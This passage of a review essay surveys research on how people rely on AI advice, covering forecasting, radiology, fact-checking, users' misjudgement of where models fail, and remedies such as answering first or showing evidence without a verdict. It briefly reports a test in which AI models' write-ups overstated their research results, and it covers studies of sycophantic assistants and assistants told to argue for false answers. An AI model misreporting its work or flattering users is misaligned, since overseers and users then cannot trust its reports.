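But the advanced trainees did almost equally well with sound and wrong estimates, so the estimates can't have influenced their decisions much. They seem to have judged the AI by whether it agreed with what they already thought. That protects people who are usually right, but it also means the AI can rarely correct their mistakes. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with their first impression. The early-stage trainees relied on the estimates much more, so they stood to gain more from sound estimates and lose more from wrong ones.

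The simulation probably overstates how much experience would protect against a model's errors in practice. Half of the estimates were wrong, most of those by a wide margin, so a trainee who knew the subject could notice the problem quickly. Rare, small errors would be harder to catch. The simulation also had no condition without an estimate, so it couldn't measure how much either group gained or lost compared with working unaided.

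The very experienced readers resisted false findings on the brain scans, but the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. One possible reason is that their experiment began with a run of correct suggestions to build trust. The tasks and the sizes of the errors also differed. Experience seems to help most when the expert can check the evidence directly and the error is obvious to someone who knows what to look for.

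### Forecasting

Of the civilian tasks researchers have tested, forecasting is the closest to intelligence assessment. A forecaster asked how many migrants will cross the Mediterranean next month has to combine past figures with incomplete news about the present, much like an analyst estimating whether a neighbouring army will mobilise. Neither they nor a model can look up the answer, because the event has not happened yet. The forecaster has the advantage of usually finding out soon afterwards whether she was right.

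In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested assistants on six questions of this kind. On 21 November 2023, 991 members of the public, recruited online, forecast end-of-year figures, including migrant arrivals, the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of commercial flights.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three assistants. The first ran on GPT-4 Turbo and was told to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptionally accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Its instructions were to start from how often similar events had happened before, adjust for current information and state its uncertainty. The second used the same model but was told to be overconfident and neglect past frequencies. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

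When the researchers asked each assistant for its own forecast, the good one overestimated migrant arrivals by 20% and the flawed one by 471%. Yet people with the flawed assistant had an average error 28% lower than the control group's, and people with the good assistant had one 24% lower. The difference between the two assistant groups was small enough to be due to chance.

The question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, had a large effect on this result. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The true figure was enormous, so the flawed assistant's inflated numbers brought people closer to it. The table shows the errors with and without that question, in units that are comparable across the six questions.

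| | Control | Good assistant | Flawed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error based on medians, all questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error based on medians, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the good assistant was better than the flawed one, but even the flawed one seemed to help when errors were averaged. This is probably because participants could type any number, and a few wild guesses can dominate an average. An assistant that is wrong by half may still stop someone from being wrong by a factor of a hundred. The median error, which wild guesses barely affect, nearly doubled with the flawed assistant, from 0.15 to 0.28. A professional who already knows roughly how large the answer should be needs little protection from wild guesses, so bad advice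 would probably do her more harm than the averages suggest.

The researchers excluded the Bitcoin question after seeing the data, so these comparisons need repeating. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether either assistant was better than none.

More and less skilled forecasters gained about equally, which seems to contradict the results from law. But the researchers measured skill with only three short questions about future events and participants' guesses about how others would answer them. Participants rated as more skilled on this test were not significantly more accurate on the main questions. If the test barely separated good forecasters from poor ones, the study could not show whether good forecasters gained less.

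Schoenegger and colleagues also warned that people's contribution might be temporary. They cited chess, saying that a human could still improve a computer's play between about 1994 and 2004, but that computers then became too strong for people to help.

Language models were already becoming better forecasters. In a 2023 forecasting tournament, GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median forecast of a human crowd. Schoenegger and colleagues report that by 2024, systems that combined several models' forecasts or gave a model access to more information could come close to human accuracy.

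These comparisons test people against models, so they do not measure how much a professional would gain by consulting a model. That gain depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same questions, because a second opinion adds little if they do. If their mistakes differ, a forecaster could do better than either alone by following the model on the questions where it is more accurate, but only if she could identify those questions before the events happened.

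## Why users cannot predict where a model will fail

To know when to follow a model, a forecaster has to predict its failures from what she has seen it do. People tend to judge a model as they would a new colleague. After seeing it do something well, they expect it to do well on other work that looks similar or easier. If an assistant correctly explains a difficult clause in a treaty, its user will probably trust it to count the countries that have signed, since any lawyer who could explain the clause could also count. But the model might still get the count wrong.

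This reasoning works for judging people because someone who can do the hard tasks in a field can usually do the easy ones too. It works less well for language models, but users have little else to go on. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* notes that developers offered no guidance on how best to use these systems, so people learned by trial and error and by sharing tips online.

### What people conclude from one answer

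*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how much people infer from a single answer from a language model. Participants recruited online estimated how likely a model was to get a particular question right, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models.

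For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one changed nobody's estimate of how the model would do on the other. When estimates did change, they changed regularly enough that a small language model trained on people's responses could often predict from the two questions whether a change would occur. It predicted that people would revise their expectations after 46% of wrong answers but only 32% of right ones. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colours would probably not change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would.

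The same habits led people who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, answer one question correctly to become more confident in it on another question that it then got wrong. The model calculated a quantity in economics correctly but failed at simple arithmetic. It correctly tracked which football players had swapped positions in one puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. It identified what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on but gave the wrong answer when asked whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly immoral.

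A better model can therefore mislead its users more. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 problems of each of the three types. She learns that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, so she gives it only those problems and gets 100 right answers. The stronger model impresses her so much that she gives it all 300, and she gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. That is 100 more right answers than she got from the weaker model, but she is worse off overall if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

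The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing each model's answers with what people would have expected after seeing one of its other answers. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model that was more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who needed to be 99% sure.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 at the strictest setting and the best model 0.392. The scores came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap that small could be chance. The expectations were also only estimates from the small language model. Still, the scores show that people would have been badly wrong about all eight models. At the strictest setting, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it failed, and a score near 0.38 means people would have given the model about a 60%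 chance of getting those questions right.

### What is hard for people may be easy for a model

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people make these mistakes because they assume that the same tasks are difficult for a model as for themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux call this assumption human projection.

In this invented example, a teacher judges a new student. She starts out thinking the student is equally likely to be strong or weak, and she knows how often each kind of student solves each kind of problem. The last two columns give the chance that the student is strong after a single answer.

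| Problem | Strong students who solve it | Weak students who solve it | Chance of being strong after a right answer | Chance of being strong after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Hard | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

Solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of a lack of ability than failing a hard one. A teacher is right to judge students this way, but the same reasoning would mislead her about a model if the problems that people find easy were no easier for the model.

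Dreyfuss and Raux write the assumption as a formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, people correctly judge what is difficult for the AI, and if λ is 1, they treat the AI exactly like a person.

To test this, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people differed from their difficulty for the model. In August 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people, including those that nearly everybody solved.

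They then paid 1,133 people to predict how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on particular problems. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their prediction by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, though they should have hardly lowered it at all for ChatGPT. Participants also updated their predictions like the teacher, losing more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem and gaining more when it solved a hard one.

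People also tend to expect a model to make the choices a person would make. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the decisions GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second experiment to test whether practice would correct this. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both the 30 easy problems and the 30 hard ones, while people were right 78% of the time on the easy problems and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to assign easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI.

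Among participants whose AI had a name and appeared to type its replies, 34% chose it for both kinds at the end. When the researchers presented the AI as a nameless "black box", 15% did, and the share who picked the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

Projection may not explain all the remaining mistakes. A participant who divided the 30 easy problems equally would have seen 15 results from people and 15 from the AI. The margin of error on the difference would then be about 32 percentage points, while the true difference was only 12, so even someone who analyzed the results perfectly would often have picked wrongly. But participants in both groups had this problem, so it doesn't explain why the human-like presentation led to more mistakes.

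Projection can also make people abandon a useful tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some failed answers from Dewey, a usually accurate parenting chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but only some misread the question in a way a person might. For instance, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. A strange mistake would be a bad sign in a human adviser, but it was weak evidence of how often Dewey was right.

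### Boundaries that people can learn

With enough practice, users might stop relying on analogies with people and learn where a particular model fails. Whether they can depends on the pattern of its errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a computer game about an assembly line.

Players had to decide whether each object on the line was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. A player who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead have the computer work out the correct answer, which earned nothing. The objects' defects were random, so players could not become experts at spotting them and could only learn when to trust Marvin.

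Marvin was right about 80% of the time in the basic game, so a player who always accepted Marvin's answer would on average earn nothing (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to work out the rule behind Marvin's errors. In one game, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before about the 45th object.

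Players earned less when the rule was more complicated, for example when Marvin failed on red squares and also on small circles. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible rules to consider.

Inconsistent errors made learning harder still. Players improved with practice when Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of objects in the problem category and always right on the rest. When it was wrong on 85% of objects in the category and 15% of those outside it, only about half of the players made the best choice, and they hardly improved.

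The payments may explain part of that result. In the last version, accepting Marvin's advice outside the problem category earned an average of 1 cent per object (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when he never failed there. So players had less reason to keep accepting after a loss, even if they had worked out the rule.

Marvin's errors were still far simpler than a language model's. The objects in the game had a few visible features, such as size, shape and colour, while two requests to a language model can differ in many more ways. Llama-2's results on the two football puzzles suggest that people may not notice the difference that makes a model fail. Players also learned the right answer after every object and saw dozens of objects of the same type, which few professionals can do with the cases they judge. If people struggle to learn an inconsistent boundary in this game, they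 will probably find it harder in ordinary work.

### Reading an answer for signs of error

Users may not recognise a failure even after reading the answer. In the brand case, people who did not know the solution gave high marks to wrong notes written with GPT-4. People can often detect a colleague's doubt or a weak argument from the way it is expressed, but those signs may be missing from work written with a model.

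*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell whether an individual answer from a model is right. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in ten academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

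The researchers then measured how often people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would produce the correct order 50% of the time. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations got the order right 59% to 60% of the time.

The models' internal probabilities were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer as it responds. Researchers can read these probabilities, but users normally see only the text. Right answers had higher probabilities than wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations did not include it.

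Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time. When they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", they did so 57% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This result depends partly on the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models' internal probabilities were low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected a model to do better might have been correct about a more typical set of questions. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the internal probabilities separated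 them fairly well on the same questions.

Few of the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study knew the subjects they were asked about. When they rejected a model's multiple-choice answer, their own answer was right only 33% of the time, and the model's was right 39% of the time. An expert should do better in her own field, as the advanced radiology trainees did when risk estimates were badly wrong. But an expert who consults a model because she is unsure is more like the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

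### Learning requires feedback

The players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned because they found out after each object whether Marvin had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens without that information. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers.

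The assistant was a language model told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, even if the answer was false. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. The table shows how often students ended up agreeing with it in that conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each question? | Assistant previously right every time | Assistant previously wrong every time |
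|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on an assistant that had repeatedly misled them, but 61% of those who were unsure still accepted its answer after seeing it fail four times. Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on how much students relied on it. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance.

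The third experiment is the most useful because the researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Nearly half of the students who had a consistently wrong assistant and no feedback gave up their correct answer.

The students could often tell that something was wrong. In the first four conversations without feedback, they accepted 81% of the assistant's arguments for right answers that they had disagreed with, but only 48% of its arguments for wrong ones. But their doubts did not make them more cautious in the fifth conversation. If a student disagrees with an assistant and never finds out who was right, the disagreement gives her little reason to trust it less.

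Students also relied on the assistant from the first conversation, and mainly changed their behaviour when feedback exposed its errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which used adults recruited online, participants agreed with an assistant running on GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. Agreement with GPT-5 in the last conversation was 90% when it had a perfect record and 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Participants may have assumed that a machine performs more consistently than a person. GPT-5 may also have been better at explaining the answers it got right.

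Real assistants are not told to argue for falsehoods, so an ordinary mistake would probably be less persuasive than these percentages suggest. The participants weren't professionals working in their own field, and five short conversations gave them little experience. Months of use could teach a professional more, but only if she learns how her cases turned out. An analyst who estimates an adversary's intentions may never learn what they were.

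### How the frontier moves

What a user learns about where a model fails may soon be out of date. In August 2023 ChatGPT 3.5 failed nearly a fifth of Dreyfuss and Raux's school mathematics problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI described the work in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Anyone who still avoids using language models for mathematics because of what they saw in 2023 is making a serious mistake.

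GPT-4's failure on the Kleding brand case also dates from 2023. Researchers could run the case on a current model in minutes, but nobody seems to have published the result. Even if a current model solved it, that would not show that failures on other tasks had become easier to predict.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that it hasn't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which models had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results, so a reader who relied on them would have missed how far the models fell short. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they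 already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that models have become more inventive.

Models also did poorly at judging research. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 10 points, so the newer models may not be worse than the older one. But there is no sign that they are better, even though models improved greatly at mathematics over the same months.

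A model can be good at mathematics and still be poor at judging which of two research proposals is stronger, although most people would expect a person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis to judge them well. One possible reason is that a computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it for right answers. They cannot so easily check whether a research proposal is promising. If that is the reason, success in mathematics is a particularly poor guide to performance on judgment tasks, where right answers are scarce or arrive late.

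Improving a model's accuracy can even make people perform worse for a time. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), also by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, used the assembly-line game again and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% after 75 of 150 objects. Players earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right, they earned less than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they kept trusting it where it was no longer reliable.

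Their earnings settled again once they had learned the new pattern, so an occasional update might do little lasting harm. Frequent updates could leave users always learning a boundary that is about to change. Ordinary retraining can cause new errors of this kind. The researchers trained simple programs to predict outcomes such as whether a hospital patient would die, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The later versions were more accurate overall, but they correctly answered only 40% to 76% of the cases the earlier versions had got right, depending on the program and the task. These programs were much cruder than language models and changed more between versions than a commercial assistant usually would, so the percentages do not apply to language-model assistants.

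Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that people make two opposite mistakes as an AI improves. While it still fails at things they find easy, they underrate it and adopt it too late. Once it has impressed them enough, they use it for everything, including tasks that people still do better.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

As models improve, users see fewer failures to learn from. Suppose a model fails at one kind of request, which makes up 5% of a user's requests, and gets everything else right. The chance that her first 20 requests include none of that kind is 0.95^20, or about 36%. She could then easily conclude that the model is reliable for all her work. If the model does fail but nobody tells her that the answer was wrong, she will count it as another success.

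She also has less reason to check when one answer in a hundred is wrong than when one in five is. Checking takes time and will rarely find an error, so it is natural to do it less.

Research on older kinds of automation supports this concern. Lyell and Coiera's review found more automation bias when systems were consistently accurate. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) similarly reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, or at the end of a shift.

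The evidence on workload is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), clinical software warned participants about possible mistakes in prescriptions. Participants missed mistakes when the software gave no warning, and they followed some incorrect warnings. Neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made these errors more common.

The finding about reliable systems is also limited because Lyell and Coiera compared steady accuracy with varying accuracy, not a model that errs often with one that errs rarely. A language model's accuracy varies widely between tasks. That variation might keep users alert if they could see it, but someone whose requests mostly fall inside the frontier will find the model consistently accurate.

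A user who catches a smaller share of a model's errors may still let fewer through if the model makes fewer. Suppose a model errs in 10 cases out of 100 and its user catches 6 of the errors, so 4 get through. If a better model errs in only 2 cases, at most 2 errors get through, even if she catches neither. But if the better model errs in 5 cases and she has become so trusting that she catches none, all 5 get through. A more accurate model therefore leads to more uncaught errors only if the share of errors its user misses rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The language-model experiments have not followed the same professionals through several generations of models, so they cannot show whether this happens.

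## Training, order of work and other remedies tested

If professionals can't predict where a model will fail, their employers can try to change how those professionals use it. Researchers have tested training, rules about whether the person or the model answers first, prompts to stop and think, changes to what the assistant displays, and dividing tasks between people and models in advance. Many participants were members of the public recruited online, so the results are only a rough guide to how professionals would respond.

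Most of these studies didn't record people's first answers, so they can't report adoption and resistance rates. Several instead report over-reliance (how often people accept wrong output) and under-reliance (how often they reject right output). A remedy that reduced over-reliance probably raised resistance, and one that reduced under-reliance probably raised adoption. The measures don't correspond exactly because over-reliance and under-reliance also include mistakes people would have made alone.

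### Training

Training can teach people how to prompt a model for a good answer or how to check whether an answer is right.

Better prompting can improve the advice itself. If a physician tells a model that she suspects pneumonia and asks whether it agrees, it may agree even when she is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. She can reduce this risk by asking for the likely causes without naming one. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether people can learn to avoid this problem. Sixty participants ranked items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an assistant, both before and after a lesson on prompting. The lesson was either general or focused on sycophancy.

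After the lesson, the assistant repeated fewer of the participants' own wrong rankings, so its advice improved, but errors still spread through the conversations. The lesson dealt with what participants told the assistant rather than how they judged its replies, so someone could get better results from such training without becoming better at recognising a wrong answer.

There is less evidence on training people to check a model's output. The 20-hour course in Pakistan and the half-hour overview in the consulting experiment both covered the risk of errors, but the model's errors still lowered the scores of people who had taken this training. Neither experiment compared people trained only in checking with untrained people, so neither shows whether training in checking reduces the loss.

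Even good training in how to check answers may not remove the loss, because people still won't know in advance which answers are wrong. Checking every answer thoroughly takes up much of the time the assistant saves, but people who check only the suspicious ones will miss errors that look sound.

### Answering before or after the model

Reading the model's answer early can stop an expert from forming her own view, so one remedy is to have her answer first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders, model first and physician first, in a trial with 70 American physicians. The trial used the six cases and marking scheme from Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with physicians.

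The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see GPT-4's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into GPT-4. It showed them where its assessment agreed and disagreed with theirs and commented on each diagnosis, and they then decided whether to revise their answers. The physicians who saw GPT-4's output first could also ask for this comparison.

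| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% interval) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | – | – |
| GPT-4 first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) | 10.5 |
| Physician first, then GPT-4 | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | 11.5 |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% | – | – |

The top row shows how the 43 physicians who answered before consulting GPT-4 scored on their first answers. Some of their later gain may therefore have come simply from reconsidering their answers.

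The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, scores were 8.9 points higher for physicians who saw GPT-4's output first (95% interval, 1.1 to 16).

GPT-4 scored higher than the unaided physicians on the trial's cases, so deferring to it usually helped. But the trial did not report separate results for cases where GPT-4 was wrong, which is where an independent first answer should be most useful. Its results therefore don't show that seeing the model's answer first is safer.

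Physicians who answered first may also have received a less independent second opinion. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in its prompt. In the journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the researchers checked a sample of 58 cases. When the prompt included a physician's three diagnoses, GPT-4's supposedly independent list contained all three 48% of the time. When the prompt included no diagnoses, the list contained all three of a comparable physician's diagnoses 3% of the time. An organisation could avoid this by keeping the expert's answer out of the prompt until the model has given its own.

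Both orders probably raised adoption. Access to ordinary GPT-4 added only 2 points in Goh and colleagues' trial, in which many physicians asked narrow questions. Everett and colleagues had physicians paste in the whole case. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for the larger gains, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But their trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4, and their physicians had more experience with such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh and colleagues' trial.

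Recording the expert's answer before she sees the model's preserves a judgment the model has not influenced and shows where the two disagree. In the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, the physician and CORA were both right in 473 of 736 decisions, only one of them was right in 219, and both were wrong in 44. The figures don't show in how many of those 44 decisions they chose the same wrong answer, but even if they did in all of them, 91% of the answers they agreed on were right. When they disagreed, CORA was right in only 65% to 78% of cases. An expert with limited time could therefore focus on checking the roughly one third of decisions where she and the model disagree.

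The same trial showed that experts who record a correct answer do not always keep it. Recording an answer first also takes time. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians who answered first spent 57 seconds longer per case than the others, though this difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Physicians who answered first completed an average of 3.4 cases in the hour available, compared with 4 for the others.

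### Prompts to reflect

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, distinguishes remedies that make people weigh the evidence themselves from those that help them judge how reliable the system is. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to make people weigh the evidence. They require a user to complete a step before accepting a model's output, such as giving a reason why it might be wrong.

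Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two such steps in an online experiment with 214 people. Participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans and carried it over into the draft. After a first look, participants did one of the following:

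- **Assumptions:** they chose a step in the plan and identified what the model had taken for granted.
- **What if:** they chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **No prompt:** they clicked a button to continue.

They then wrote feedback on the output, and the researchers judged from it whether they had noticed the error or objected to sound work.

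People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. Under-reliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The experiment suggests that the choice of question matters, but it does not show that either question is better than none.

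A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, Ghosh and colleagues put accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if question. This reverses the original order, and people now do better on flawed work than on sound work, which is also the opposite of the unadjusted results. Ghosh and colleagues may therefore have counted wrong judgments as right ones in the adjusted analysis. If so, the assumptions question probably reduced mistakes compared with no prompt, but otherwise it probably increased them.

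Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one, but doing both did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so their opinions would not have helped an employer choose between the prompts. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but people often disliked the steps that worked best.

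### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also show its findings without giving its conclusion. The user then has to reach her own conclusion and cannot copy a wrong one from the assistant.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An assistant, also built on Gemini, had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

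| What raters saw | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is not a published figure but follows from the others, because the assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

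Showing raters only the evidence helped them when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right but did serious harm when they were wrong. Evidence alone therefore seems to have raised adoption without lowering resistance, while the full output raised adoption further but lowered resistance. The supportive citations in the dermatology trial had a similar double effect, but they were shown with an answer.

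Whether to show a verdict therefore depends on how often it is right. If the percentages in the table held, raters would do better with the full output once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues also found that some other forms of assistance beat evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

Raters over-relied on the assistant even though they were warned in several places on the screen that the assistant's output could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, but this didn't reduce over-reliance.

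Showing evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the uncertain sentences, the evidence no longer helped raters significantly, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than unassisted raters. Experts may be more like these practised raters than the beginners in the table.

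### Choosing which analysis to show

More explanation doesn't necessarily help people judge a recommendation. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical program recommended an answer and was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then explained how each fact in the profile might have contributed to the program's recommendation, for example that ten years of education made a high income less likely.

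In the first experiment, with 284 people, GPT-4's comments did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people saw the comments all at once or one at a time.

Li and colleagues then built a program to choose which comments to show. For each profile, it predicted what a person would decide alone and combined this prediction with the recommendation to estimate the right answer. It then picked the comments most likely to lead the person to that answer. In a second experiment with 844 people, the selected comments reduced over-reliance on both tasks, but under-reliance was not significantly lower than in the other groups that saw recommendations. People who saw the selected comments were also more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation on the income task, but not significantly more accurate on the reoffending task.

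The program steered people through the comments it chose. On the income task, 64% of those comments supported the recommendation when the program classified it as right, compared with 11% when the program classified it as wrong. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push judges towards harsher treatment of a particular group. The method helps only if the program is better than its users at detecting wrong recommendations.

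### Sorting tasks by measured accuracy

An organisation that knows where a model is likely to be wrong can let the model handle the cases where it is more accurate than experts and give experts the rest. Experts then no longer have to decide case by case whether to trust the model, so the organisation may not need to guide that decision.

Jain and colleagues tested this on their full set of 1,918 sentences. The assistant judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and used people's majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. The gain is simple to calculate:

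gain over the model alone = share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − model's accuracy on those cases)

People were right on 71.3% of these sentences and the model on 60.5%. Because these sentences made up 14.6% of the total, overall accuracy rose by only about 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people could also see the assistant's evidence, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the sentences and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that second improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

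These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the results. The method also depends on the model being right more often when it is more confident. That was true here, but Jain and colleagues caution that it may not be true of other models.

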